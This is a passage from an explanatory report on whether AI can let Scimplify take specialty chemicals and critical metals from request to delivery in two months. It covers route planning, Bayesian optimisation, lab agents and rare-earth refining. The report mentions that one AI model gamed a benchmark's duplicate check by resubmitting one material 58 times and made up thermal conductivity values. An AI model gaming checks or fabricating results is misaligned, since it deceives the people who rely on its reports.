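| Choice of plant | Matching equipment, permits and free dates | Inspection; waiting for a vessel |
| Technology transfer | Drafting and checking instructions | Training operators and adapting equipment |
| Validation batches | Spotting drift in the data | Making the batches; ageing tests |
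| Qualification | Preparing documents | The customer's trials |
| Registration | Drafting the application | The regulator's review |
| Shipping | Customs papers and bookings | The journey |

Automation can greatly shorten a single stage. *Accelerated drug development using a digital formulator* describes an automated system that went from measuring a powder's properties to making tablets within specification in six hours. The system, which combined software with a machine that made and tested the tablets, covered only one step in developing a medicine.

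How much such gains shorten the whole project depends on how much of the project they touch. Let T be the old total time, p the share of it that AI can speed up, and s the number of times faster that share becomes. If the stages follow one another, then:

New time = T(1 − p) + pT/s

The work that AI does not speed up limits how short a project can be, a relation computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes half of a 12-month project five times faster, the project takes 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 months. Even if that half took no time, the project would still take six months.

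For AI alone to cut a project from 12 months to two, the work it doesn't speed up can take at most two months. So p, the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, has to be at least 83%, or 89% if the project originally took 18 months. Those minimums assume that the AI-assisted work becomes instantaneous. If it becomes ten times faster, they rise to 93% and 99%. Even if AI speeds up all the work, reaching two months requires at least a sixfold speed-up for a 12-month project and a ninefold speed-up for an 18-month one.

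*Roadmap for the accelerated development and clinical translation of fluorescent tracers* reports that developing a fluorescent tracer, a dye that helps doctors see diseased tissue, used to take about 20 months. Small-scale laboratory work took nine of those months, or 45%. Even if software cut that time to zero, technology transfer, ageing tests and validation batches would still take 11 months. Specialty chemicals need less testing than medical products, so AI could affect a larger share of the work at Scimplify. But an 83% reduction would have to include much of the time that chemists and plant operators spend waiting for physical processes to finish.

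### Other ways to deliver in two months

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that somebody already knew how to make the material. Srivastava told Indian Chemical News that Scimplify picks promising molecules and starts process development "well ahead of market demand". A customer who asks for one of them sees a two-month delivery, even if chemists began work a year earlier. This helps the customer, but it moves development ahead of the order without shortening it. Earlier work helped Pfizer in a similar way. Suppliers could restart production of one of its building blocks because an older hepatitis drug had used it. Dated laboratory notebooks would show whether Scimplify's work began before the customer's request, and a partner plant's old batch records would show whether the plant had made the compound before.

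An idle plant with the right equipment also saves time, because the order doesn't have to wait for a vessel to come free or for engineers to install a condenser. The plant's production schedule and equipment change records would show how much of the time saved came from this.

Running stages in parallel can save months without any new technology. The tracer developers cut their time from 20 months to 12 by reorganising their stages. Pfizer took its sodium salt from laboratory demonstration to the launch factory in 13 weeks because it paid for each stage before knowing whether the drug worked. Halford reports that the wider effort involved more than 100 people at about 20 sites, and that Pfizer put nearly $1.5 billion into developing and making Paxlovid before its authorisation. Kai Rossen, who edits a process chemistry journal, told Halford that only a drug company among the ten largest could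 have managed it. If Scimplify overlaps its stages, it should have purchase orders for bulk raw materials dated before the laboratory trials ended. It should also have some write-offs from projects where it bought the materials and the process then failed.

Those 13 weeks covered a change to one intermediate in a route that Pfizer already ran, so Scimplify is unlikely to regularly take an entirely new process to full production in two months. A 20 kg batch with looser quality rules is more plausible in that time.

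The delivered material could also be a sample. Making one kilogram in a large laboratory avoids most of the cooling and mixing problems, and the sample can be shipped by air. A customer might need it to begin a year of qualification, so delivery in two months could still be followed by a long wait for regular supply. The shipping documents would show the quantity, and the date of the first repeat order would show when regular supply began.

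Finally, Santhosh gave no average, so two months may be the company's best result. If nine projects took 12 months each and a tenth took two, the average would be 11 months. Checking this would require a list of every project Scimplify began in a given year, including those it abandoned, with the dates of the request, the first plant batch and the customer's acceptance.

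## Experiments with AI in chemical process development

Researchers have tested AI mostly on the laboratory stages of process development, where a failed trial costs little. Some programs plan routes, some look for better reaction conditions, and some run experiments with little human direction. AI has most clearly saved time in the search for conditions. At the Swiss drug maker Roche, four weeks of AI-guided experiments improved on a process that had taken six months to develop. That result was at gram scale, far below the quantities a partner plant makes.

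### Planning routes

Chemists plan a synthesis route backwards from the target molecule. They work out which simpler molecules could combine to make it, then how to make those, and stop when they reach chemicals they can buy. Older planning programs choose each backward step from a library of reactions taken from patents and papers. Newer ones use language models, which can propose steps that no library contains.

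*Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,098 complicated molecules found in nature. AiZynthFinder, a widely used library-based planner, had up to 30 minutes per molecule and found a complete route for 13.8% of them. SynthEx uses a language model for the overall strategy and AiZynthFinder for the simple pieces left over, and it found complete routes for 63.9%. The gap was much smaller on a set of simpler molecules, where SynthEx found routes for 95% and AiZynthFinder for 80%. Most specialty chemicals are probably closer to the simpler set, so a company like Scimplify would gain less than the results on the complicated molecules suggest.

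To judge the quality of SynthEx's routes, ten chemists rated 148 key steps, some from SynthEx and some from published syntheses, without knowing which was which. They rated the two groups about equally for feasibility and SynthEx's steps slightly lower for strategic value. But the comparison covered only the 47 of 70 molecules for which SynthEx had arrived at a strategy similar to the published one, so it left out the cases where SynthEx chose a different strategy, perhaps wrongly. Nobody made any of the molecules by SynthEx's routes, though one of the chemists intends to try one.

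*A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) reports that its model, ECNU-ChemGPT, gave valid predictions for 242 of 262 published drug routes but exactly matched only 13, or 5%. A different route isn't necessarily worse, since most molecules can be made in several ways and the published way isn't always the best. Still, "valid" is a low standard for choosing a factory process.

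*ReTRACE* (2026) reports an audit of 40 routes from its trained model, in which reviewers rejected an average of 0.72 steps per route, compared with 1.65 for the base model. The improvement is large, but a single unworkable step is enough to make a route fail. The practical changes that followed one chemist's review included a starting material that was easier to get, a temporary protecting group to prevent a side reaction, and buying one component ready-made.

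When set to favour low cost, the same study's scoring system gave a six-step route and an eight-step route almost the same score (0.6974 and 0.6967). The two extra steps would matter in a plant. If each step gives a 90% yield, six steps keep 53% of the material and eight keep 43%, and every extra step takes up a vessel. According to *Bridging Chemists and AI* (2026), evaluating routes is now the bottleneck, because cost, safety, supply and ease of scale-up often conflict. *RetroPlanner* (2026), which describes another such program, says its routes need expert review and experiments before any laboratory uses them.

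Planning software can therefore save days of searching, and it may find a cheaper route that chemists had missed.

### How Bayesian optimisation works

Each reaction in a route needs a suitable temperature, solvent, catalyst and so on. Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for finding good conditions in a small number of experiments. It works in a loop:

1. Run a first set of experiments spread across the possible conditions.
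2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For every untried condition, the model gives an expected yield and an uncertainty.
3. Score the untried conditions with a rule that favours both high expected yield and high uncertainty, and run the best-scoring batch.
4. Add the new results, fit the model again and repeat, until yields stop improving or the budget runs out.

Suppose a chemist can change only the temperature and the amount of catalyst. Before any trials, she expects a yield of about 40%, give or take 20 percentage points. Her first trial, at 60°C with 2% catalyst, gives 50%. The model assumes that similar conditions give similar yields. If a second condition differs from the first by ΔT degrees and Δc percentage points of catalyst, a common measure of their similarity is:

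s = exp(−½[(ΔT/20)² + Δc²])

This equals 1 for identical conditions and approaches 0 for very different ones. After one trial, the model's estimates for any other condition are:

Expected yield = 40 + s × (50 − 40)

Uncertainty = 20 × √(1 − s²)

| Untried condition | Similarity to first trial | Expected yield | Uncertainty | Yield + uncertainty | Yield + 2 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
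| 70°C, 2% catalyst | 0.88 | 49 | 9 | 58 | 68 |
| 80°C, 2% catalyst | 0.61 | 46 | 16 | 62 | 78 |
| 100°C, 4% catalyst | 0.02 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The chemist would try 70°C next if she considered only expected yield. If she adds the uncertainty to the expected yield once, 80°C becomes the best choice. If she adds it twice, the best choice is the distant condition, which she knows almost nothing about. The weight on uncertainty controls how much the search explores.

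Suppose she runs the second and third conditions and gets 62% and 15%. When she fits the model again, the estimate for 70°C and 2% catalyst, which she has never tried, rises from 49% to 58%, and its uncertainty shrinks from 9 points to 3. The estimate for 100°C and 3% catalyst falls from 41% to 33%. Her next batch would probably stay near 80°C and 2% catalyst.

An experienced chemist could do this by judgment with only two settings. The method is more useful when there are dozens of catalysts and solvents to combine and no obvious order in which to try them.

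### Minerva at Roche

*Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach with software called Minerva. Chemists at Roche and the Swiss university EPFL used it to choose experiments for a robot that runs 96 tiny reactions at a time on a plate. Their first reaction joined two carbon-based fragments using nickel, which is far cheaper than the usual palladium but harder to work with. The chemists listed plausible catalysts, solvents, bases and temperatures, which gave 88,000 possible combinations.

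Chemists first designed two plates themselves, covering 96 different conditions, each run twice. The best yield was about 5%. Minerva then started from scratch and reached 76% after five plates. (These yields are the product's share of the signal in a chemical analysis, so they are approximate.)

Most of that improvement didn't come from machine learning. Minerva's first plate used a standard formula to spread 96 conditions across the options, before the software had any results to learn from, and its best yield was already 51%. That result accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain over the chemists' plates, which tested the same number of distinct conditions. The chemists had picked nickel compounds that turned out to be weaker. They had also expected the most important choice to be the ligand, a molecule that attaches to the nickel and adjusts its behaviour, but it hardly mattered.

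The remaining 25 points came from four more plates. The software was still exploring, so for the last plate the researchers overrode its usual settings to focus it on the best conditions found so far. The laboratory result therefore reflects more experiments and human judgement as well as machine learning. The evidence that learning itself helps comes from simulations, where Bayesian optimisation beat evenly spread sampling on every dataset when both used the same number of experiments.

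The researchers then applied Minerva to two reactions used to make drug ingredients. In about four weeks, it found conditions that gave yields above 95% for the first, another nickel reaction. During that search, the second plate of reactions, run at lower temperatures, gave yields of no more than 12%, and the software then went back to higher temperatures.

The existing process for the second reaction had a high yield but produced an impurity that was hard to remove. Minerva searched 39,600 combinations, and its best conditions cut the impurity from 3.8% to under 0.5% when repeated at gram scale. This took four weeks, compared with six months for the original process development.

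That is the best evidence in this field for a claim like Scimplify's, because it measures time on an industrial problem, but it is a single before-and-after comparison. The chemists didn't give Minerva the old data, but they chose the options it searched, and they already knew that the reaction worked and which impurity to look for. No second team tackled the same problem by traditional methods with the same robot and knowledge, so some of the five months saved may be due to those advantages rather than to Minerva. Roche still seems to find the software useful, since Sin and colleagues report that the company is adopting it in several process chemistry projects.

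### Fewer experiments, and help from language models

Bayesian optimisation sometimes needs only tens of reactions. In *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*, Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) used it with four starting materials and two possible routes. They converted over 80% of each starting material after 23 experiments in total, about 0.2% of the possible combinations. They used an automated laboratory, but a small team could run 23 reactions by hand in a couple of weeks.

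Basic Bayesian optimisation uses no chemical knowledge beyond what the user builds in. A language model is trained on a great deal of published chemistry and can suggest a sensible starting point. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, compared language models with Bayesian optimisation and random choice on six datasets, each containing 768 to 5,684 completed experiments. They recommend language models for choosing among many distinct options, such as catalysts and solvents, when there is money for only a few trials. They recommend Bayesian optimisation for settings that vary smoothly, for pursuing several goals at once, or for unfamiliar chemistry.

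The catalyst and solvent are usually fixed by the time a process reaches a partner plant. The remaining choices are mostly temperatures, times and quantities, so the older statistical method may suit them better.

Language models and statistical models can also work together. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) simulated reactions with six settings, including temperature and catalyst amount. A standard optimiser came close to the best yield, but slowly. A method that relied on a language model began well and then stopped improving. Using a language model to choose the early experiments and a statistical model to refine them gave a final yield at least as good as the standard optimiser's, in substantially fewer trials. However, the simulated reactions were equations written for the test, and real reactions are messier.

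The 2025 review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* argues that the most informative studies give each method the same number of experiments and include strong specialised optimisers. Many impressive results, including the best-known one from an AI agent, don't meet that standard.

### Agents and automated laboratories

An agent is a system in which a language model plans work, uses tools and decides what to do next. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one announced that an agent had improved a reaction used to make drugs. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 proposed the research, and Molecule.one's own agent, Maria, turned the plans into instructions for an automated laboratory. The reaction, Chan–Lam coupling, joins nitrogen to carbon, but it had long given poor yields with primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds found in some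 cancer drugs and antibacterials.

GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO, which surprised the chemists. According to 听雨 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's article *GPT发AI原创新成果了*, the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated 14 combinations of starting materials by hand. Yields improved in 11 of them and more than doubled in eight. These repeats were at bench scale, as R&D World reported, so the effect was not limited to the microlitre volumes the robots use.

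The baseline was the same reaction without TEMPO. No human team or standard optimiser had 10,000 reactions to run on the problem, so the result shows that the system can find a real improvement, but not whether it does so faster or more cheaply than chemists would.

People also did more than the phrase "near-autonomous" suggests. They wrote the prompts and picked four proposals for the laboratory from the top of a list of thousands. They stopped the system from using one solvent because they feared it would react with the strong oxidants in the control experiments. Such a reaction could be dangerous in a production vessel.

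The discovery is more useful for inventing drugs than for manufacturing them. A chemist testing hundreds of possible drugs needs only a little of each and can accept a 25% yield, but a factory at that yield would lose three-quarters of an expensive ingredient. The reaction also takes 18 hours at 60°C however quickly the software plans, according to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*. Robots shorten a series of experiments by running many reactions at once.

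A plant manager would care more about cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and its automated laboratory cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The process used the machinery of cells outside living cells, so the saving may not carry over to chemical production in solvent-filled steel reactors.

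Agents can also write procedures for people to follow. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a 71% success rate for MOSAIC, a system that builds on published reaction procedures. Its procedures are a good starting point for a bench chemist, but a company that promises delivery dates would have to check each one first, because at that rate a process with three new steps would work throughout only about 36% of the time, if failures were independent.

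### Proposing a material and making it

Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up, has run a test closer to Scimplify's new markets. Its *Material Discovery Bench* asked seven AI models to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could help cool stacked computer chips. A proposal passed if calculations showed that the material conducted heat and blocked electricity well enough, was reasonably stiff and had a stable arrangement of atoms. More than 500 proposals passed.

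Each model also had to write a recipe for making its material as a thin film. A language model graded the recipes against criteria written by specialists, who also checked its grading. The grader rated one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, plausible enough for a laboratory to attempt. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's other 79 recipes, 65 had critical flaws and 14 could be tried but were unlikely to succeed. All 43 recipes from another model, Kimi K3, had critical flaws.

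The usual problem was that the recipe offered no reasonable way to form the intended crystal structure. A stability calculation checks whether atoms already in place would stay there. To put them in place, a recipe needs ingredients that carry each element to the surface, at a temperature and pressure where the intended structure grows before an easier one does. The same elements can often form several stable compounds, and a poor recipe makes a different one.

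The score of one in 500 is only a rough measure of this gap. The grader did not make any of the materials, so it may have rejected recipes that would work and approved one that would not. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) noted on 20 October that the company was trying to make that material but had not reported success. It added that "new" here meant only that nobody had a record of depositing the material as a thin film under the required conditions. Some of the compounds themselves may already be known.

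The models also cheated. On one earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of it, which got past the duplicate check. On another, it made up thermal conductivity values. A company that let software propose or approve processes would need measurements the software couldn't alter.

Simpler methods also generate candidates well. Szymanski and Bartel (2025) found in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* that established methods, such as swapping one ion for a similar one in a known compound, beat generative AI at producing novel materials. Detailed recipes are harder to generate. In *A chemically-aware validation framework for benchmarking large language models*, Zhang (2026) scores the outline of an AI-written procedure separately from its exact quantities and settings, because a model can get the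 outline right and those details wrong.

AI does better when people already know how to make the material and the software can learn from each attempt. UChicago News' *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes a robotic system that deposits thin films of silver, measures them and adjusts its settings. The system, which students built for under $100,000, reached the desired properties in 2.3 attempts on average. Silver is simple and well understood, so this was an easy case.

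Scimplify's work is usually more like the silver films than the new insulators, because someone has already made the compound its customer wants. The poor recipes in Material Discovery Bench therefore don't show much about whether SciNode could help Scimplify. They are better evidence against the broader idea that AI can now invent a critical material and get it into production soon afterwards.

### What carries over to partner plants

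Most of the successful experiments involved organic reactions, so they are more relevant to Scimplify's existing network of plants than to its plans for rare earths. They ranged in scale from microlitres to a flask, which is too small to reveal the cooling and crystallisation problems of a large vessel. An optimiser that maximises only yield could select conditions that a plant can't use.

Engineers could reduce that risk by restricting the search. Minerva already excludes known dangerous mixtures and temperatures above a solvent's boiling point, and it can limit each plate to the two temperatures its equipment can easily provide. Scimplify could do the same for a partner plant by ruling out solvents the plant can't handle and reactions that release heat faster than its vessels can remove it.

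Equipment is another obstacle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Self-Optimization of Flow Chemistry* states that robotic platforms for running many reactions can be extremely costly and often handle only batch reactions. The restriction to batch reactions hardly matters to plants that work in batches, but the cost might matter to a company with as small a scientific staff as Scimplify's. It is unclear whether Scimplify's Hyderabad laboratory has such a platform. If it doesn't, the company could still use Bayesian optimisation to choose a few dozen manual experiments.

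The bigger weakness in the evidence is that, apart from Roche's figures of six months and four weeks, these studies include little data on how long projects took, and none followed a product to a customer. Most report yield or the number of routes a program completed. Minerva's first tests prioritized yield and selectivity, according to Horizons magazine, though Philippe Schwaller, one of its developers, sees "huge potential" in other industries.

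Even so, faster laboratory work removes a real delay. The review *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis* describes finding good reaction conditions as slow and labour-intensive. A five-month saving like Roche's could be worth a great deal to a manufacturer whose Chinese supplier has stopped shipping.

Better conditions can also save time later. Roche's cleaner reaction leaves less impurity to remove, so there may be less purification to develop. A project might have been dropped if its reaction yielded only 5% after two plates, but a reaction that yields 76% is worth developing further.

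Taking five months off a 12-month project would still leave seven, so a two-month delivery would also depend on other shortcuts, such as using an idle plant or doing development work before the order.

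## Purifying rare earths and other critical metals

Roche and others used AI to improve reactions that build molecules, but refining rare earths mostly involves separating metals. Scimplify's partner plants lack the chains of tanks needed for that separation, but they could do several of the steps before and after it.

### From ore or scrap to metal

Lyon (2020), in *Advances in Solvent Extraction*, describes the usual process for ore from California's Mountain Pass mine. Workers crush and mill the rock, then use froth to float the rare earth minerals away from the rest. Acid dissolves this concentrate, leaving a solution of mixed rare earth chlorides. After the rare earths are separated from one another, the plant adds oxalic acid or sodium carbonate to each purified solution, and the rare earth settles out as a solid, which a kiln turns into an oxide. Magnet makers need metal, which producers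 commonly make by dissolving the oxide in a molten fluoride salt and passing a current through it.

The ore's composition determines how much of each rare earth a mine can produce. At Mountain Pass, nearly half of the rare earth content is cerium and another third is lanthanum, both of which are cheap. Neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, make up 16%, so each tonne of them comes with about five tonnes of cerium and lanthanum. The heavier rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, total less than 1.5%.

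Magnet scrap is a much richer source of rare earths than ore and doesn't need mining or flotation. A recycler heats the magnets to demagnetise them, grinds them and dissolves the powder in acid. The main contaminant is then iron, which is chemically quite different from the rare earths and so fairly easy to remove.

### Why neighbouring rare earths are hard to separate

Chemists usually separate metals by differences in charge, size or bonding. In water, nearly all rare earths form ions with the same charge, 3+. The electrons that distinguish one rare earth from the next are in an inner shell and take no part in bonding. The ions shrink slightly from one element to the next because the growing charge of the nucleus pulls the electrons in. A neodymium ion, for example, is less than 1% smaller than a praseodymium ion.

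Unlike most rare earths, cerium and europium can change charge in ways that make them easier to separate. Cerium can lose a fourth electron, and in that state it hardly dissolves in acid, so some plants roast the ore first and leave most of the cerium behind as a solid. Europium can gain an electron, which changes its charge from 3+ to 2+. Neodymium and praseodymium cannot be separated this way in solution.

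### Solvent extraction stage by stage

The industry's standard extractant is PC88A, an oily acid that plants dissolve in kerosene. When the kerosene mixes with the water-based metal solution, the extractant gives up three hydrogen ions for each rare earth ion it takes:

Ln³⁺ (water) + 3(HA)₂ (oil) ⇌ Ln(HA₂)₃ (oil) + 3H⁺ (water)

Here Ln is any rare earth and HA is the extractant, whose molecules pair up in the oil. The distribution ratio D is the metal's concentration in the oil divided by its concentration in the water at equilibrium. Because the reaction releases three hydrogen ions, doubling the acid concentration in the water cuts D about eightfold, other things equal.

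The separation factor is one metal's D divided by another's. For neodymium over praseodymium, Lyon gives a published value of 1.17 with PC88A. Suppose the water starts with equal amounts of the two metals, the volumes of oil and water are the same, and half the praseodymium moves into the oil. Then 54% of the neodymium moves too, so neodymium makes up 52% of the two metals in the oil, only slightly more than the original 50%.

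Plants therefore repeat the step along a row of mixer-settlers, each with a stirred chamber and a settling chamber, while the oil and water flow in opposite directions. A complete circuit has four sections:

1. **Saponification.** A base such as sodium hydroxide replaces some of the extractant's hydrogen, so that extraction won't make the water too acidic to continue.
2. **Extraction.** The oil takes up most of the neodymium, along with a good deal of praseodymium.
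3. **Scrubbing.** The plant sends part of its purified neodymium solution back to meet the loaded oil. Neodymium binds slightly more strongly, so it pushes praseodymium out into the water. Most of the purification happens here.
4. **Stripping.** Strong acid drives the neodymium out of the oil into clean water, and the oil returns to the start.

### How many stages a plant needs

At best, each stage multiplies the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium by the separation factor. If both products are to be 99.9% pure, the ratio has to go from 1:999 at one end of the row to 999:1 at the other, an overall change of 999 × 999, or about a million. The minimum number of stages N is therefore:

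N = ln[(a/(1 − a)) × (b/(1 − b))] / ln β

where a and b are the purities of the two products and β is the separation factor. Chemical engineers know the same relation from distillation as the Fenske equation. For 99.9% purity at both ends, a separation factor of 2 requires about 20 stages and a factor of 1.5 about 34. The factors that Lyon lists for PC88A give these minimums:

| Pair to separate | Separation factor | Minimum stages for 99.9% purity |
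|---|---|---|
| Lanthanum and cerium | 1.30 | 53 |
| Cerium and praseodymium | 1.09 | 160 |
| Lanthanum and praseodymium | 1.42 | 39 |
| Praseodymium and neodymium | 1.17 | 88 |
| Neodymium and samarium | 2.00 | 20 |
| Terbium and dysprosium | 1.62 | 29 |

The table shows the benefit of roasting out the cerium. Lanthanum then becomes praseodymium's nearest lighter neighbour, and the minimum falls from 160 stages to 39, though the actual reduction is smaller because some cerium always remains. Magnet makers can also use a three-to-one mixture of neodymium and praseodymium, called didymium, and a producer that sells it avoids the 88-stage separation.

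Real circuits need more stages than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the plant returns all of its product to the row. Any product the plant withdraws to sell leaves less for scrubbing. Droplets of oil also carry over with the water, and droplets of water with the oil, which undoes some of the separation.

The separation factor can shrink once the oil is full of metal. Lyon tested an alternative extractant called TODGA, with funding from the US Energy Department. In very dilute solutions, the factor between neighbouring light rare earths averaged 2.6, which would have cut the number of stages sharply. But in a working row of 24 mixer-settlers, the factor between praseodymium and cerium averaged only 1.2 in the extraction section. Lyon calculated a didymium purity of 97.1% for that row, with 86% of the neodymium and praseodymium recovered. With a factor of 3.3, purity would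 have risen to 99.7% and recovery to 96%.

A short row of stages can be enough for an easier separation. In *Separation of Adjacent Rare Earth Elements Using Solvent Extraction*, Lyon (2016) produced neodymium of just over 99% purity in a test with 18 stages, 12 of them for scrubbing. The separation was easier because the feed was already three-quarters neodymium, the scrub was a neodymium solution, and the praseodymium did not have to be pure.

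A refinery that sells every rare earth separately needs a circuit for each separation. Solvay's plant at La Rochelle in France used 18 circuits with more than 1,100 mixer-settlers, about 60 per circuit. The Saskatchewan pilot plant is much smaller, with 150 stages. A long row of mixer-settlers takes a long time to reach steady operation and holds a lot of partly separated metal, so switching it to another product is slow.

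### Purity grades and chip materials

Suppliers often describe purity by counting nines. "Three nines", or 99.9%, allows a kilogram of impurities per tonne, while "five nines", or 99.999%, allows ten grams. According to Lyon, the neodymium oxide that goes into magnets is usually 99% to 99.9% pure, and the neodymium in some finished magnets is only 96% pure. Separating neodymium and praseodymium would take at least 88 stages for both to reach three nines, and at least 147 for both to reach five.

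A purity figure also depends on which impurities the supplier counts. Suppliers often count only other rare earths, so a 99.9% neodymium oxide could contain more than 0.1% of iron, calcium or moisture. A magnet maker may tolerate some of these impurities, but a chip maker usually can't.

For example, indium phosphide, a semiconductor used in lasers for data links, contains about 4 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, so an impurity at one part per million adds about 4 × 10¹⁶ foreign atoms to that volume. Manufacturers add some elements at around that level to change how the crystal conducts electricity, so an unplanned impurity at the same level can spoil the device. Even a five-nines starting material may not be pure enough. Makers of such crystals commonly buy gallium and indium at six or seven nines.

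Solvent extraction is a poor way to reach those grades, because the acid, water, extractant and vessel walls all add trace impurities. Refiners use it or other wet methods to recover the metal, then finish with methods that add as little contamination as possible. In zone refining, a heater melts a narrow band of a solid bar and moves slowly along it. Many impurities are more soluble in the liquid than in the solid, so they travel with the molten band to the end of the bar, which the refiner cuts off. If an impurity is ten times as soluble in the liquid, one pass lowers its concentration at the starting end from 100 parts per million to about ten, and further passes lower it more. Zone refining can't remove an impurity that is equally soluble in both.

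Distillation uses differences in boiling point instead. Zinc and cadmium have boiling points less than half that of indium in Celsius, so heating indium under vacuum drives them off. Gallium melts at about 30°C, and refiners can purify it by repeatedly freezing part of it and pouring off the remaining liquid, which holds the impurities. Manufacturers can also distil some volatile compounds used in chipmaking, such as trimethylgallium. That is closer to the work of an organic chemicals plant, although trimethylgallium catches fire on contact with air.

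### CICERO, an AI system for metal recovery

The most detailed published test of AI in this field comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Energy Department laboratory in Washington state. *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks* (Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues, 2026) describes CICERO, a system that searches for ways to make one metal settle out of a mixed solution while the others stay dissolved. This technique, called selective precipitation, needs only a tank and a filter.

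Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model read an analysis of the solution and technical literature. They choose which metal is worth recovering, propose a method that uses only cheap, common chemicals, and write the code for a robot to try it in 96 small wells. An instrument then measures the metals in each solid. If the result isn't good enough, the system can plan another 96 experiments, optionally using Bayesian optimisation.

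| Starting solution | Chemicals chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater from oil and gas wells in Oklahoma | Sodium hydroxide | Magnesium at 99.4% purity and 86% yield, after one round |
| Dissolved samarium–cobalt magnets | Sodium bicarbonate and sodium hydroxide | Samarium raised from 21.9% of the metal to 85% in the first round; the best 15% of wells in the second reached 89% or more |
| Dissolved neodymium–iron–boron magnets | Sodium oxalate | Mixed rare earths at over 99% purity and 93% yield, after one round |

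Bayesian optimisation was used only for samarium. The purity needed to rank in the top 15% of wells rose from about 40% in the first round to 89% in the second, but the best well in the first round had already reached 85%. The second round mainly placed more of its wells in the range of conditions that worked.

The neodymium result is good chemistry but not new, since oxalic acid is already a standard way to precipitate rare earths. Ritchhart and colleagues say they were looking for quick, practical recipes rather than new separation methods. CICERO picked a sensible known method for a particular solution and found workable quantities, which is still useful to a recycler whose scrap keeps changing.

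The researchers also gave the system the harder problem of separating neodymium from praseodymium. The second round of 96 experiments gave a separation factor of up to 1.35. This is not strictly comparable with PC88A's 1.17, because CICERO's figure compares the solid with the starting solution, while PC88A's compares two liquids in contact.

The dissolved magnets held about four parts neodymium to one part praseodymium, so a factor of 1.35 raises the neodymium share from 80% to about 84%. Reaching 99% would take 11 such precipitations, each followed by filtering, washing and redissolving the solid. The yield was lowest where the factor was highest. If each step kept half the neodymium, only about 0.05% would remain after 11 steps, unless the plant recycled the neodymium left behind. Mixer-settlers avoid the filtering because both streams are liquid.

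Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *AI Speeds Selective and High-Yield Recovery of Critical Minerals from Industrial Waste* (2026) describes the time saved as "days instead of the months or years" of manual work. The neodymium experiments took about three days, after another three spent dissolving the magnets. The months or years are the researchers' own estimate, since no team of chemists worked on the same solutions for comparison, and a chemist who knew about oxalate might have solved the iron problem in an afternoon.

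People still carried plates between the robot, the centrifuge and the measuring instrument. They also corrected the system when it specified an oxalate solution that was too concentrated, and had to tell it where the robot's waste bin was. The researchers bought the magnets from magnet retailers, although the press release describes them as spent. Real scrap contains several grades of magnet mixed together, along with glue and coatings.

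The trials were also tiny. The largest used 20 millilitres of the oilfield water and produced about 0.11 grams of solid, in which magnesium made up 98.7% of the metal. That much water could have yielded only about 0.09 grams of magnesium hydroxide, so some of the solid was probably moisture or salt, which a purity figure based only on metals can miss. The laboratory says magnets and oilfield water are not yet recycled on an industrial scale, and argues that the method could be scaled up because its chemicals are cheap and already widely used.

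### Other Energy Department work

A project at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California could supply the comparison that CICERO lacks. It will use several AI agents to look for ways to recover cobalt, nickel and manganese from spent batteries, and will compare them with ordinary literature searches and recovery methods. AZoCleantech's *New AI Framework Aims to Improve Battery Metal Recovery* (2026) says the goal is at least 80% purity within nine months. The project was only announced in July 2026, and its target is much lower than the purity battery makers need.

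Twelve national laboratories have also joined a larger AI programme, CM2US, which covers work from mining to manufacturing. One of its leaders expects automation to allow "hundreds of experiments in days instead of years", according to Ames National Laboratory's *AI-Powered National Lab collaboration launches to secure U.S. critical minerals supply*. Ames is also working with Amazon to study whether recovering gallium from old computer hardware is feasible, according to its *Critical Materials Innovation Hub launches collaboration with Amazon*. Neither announcement reports figures for purity, yield or the amount of metal produced.

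The department's programmes have made more progress with equipment than with AI. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed a membrane-based form of solvent extraction, which Momentum Technologies now runs at a demonstration plant in Carrollton, Texas. The plant has begun processing magnet grinding waste and mine tailings at what the company calls commercial scale, according to Ames National Laboratory's *Momentum Technologies expands platform to support national supply chain*.

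AI could probably make the biggest difference by finding a better extractant. Raising the neodymium–praseodymium separation factor from 1.17 to 1.5 would cut the minimum number of stages from 88 to 34, which faster laboratory planning could not do. *USA Rare Earth announces AI, quantum computing partnership for optimised processing* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports that the miner USA Rare Earth is attempting such a search with the quantum computing company Pasqal and the AI company Raven Systems. USA Rare Earth has so far announced only an aim.

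Lyon's work on TODGA shows that a program ranking extractants only by separation factor could easily choose one that no plant could use. Of three closely related extractants, the strongest turned to gel whenever it was loaded with metal. Another never gelled but barely separated neighbouring rare earths. TODGA worked at low concentrations, where extracting a kilogram of neodymium oxide takes about 223 litres of solvent, compared with 40 litres for PC88A.

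### What Scimplify's partner plants could do

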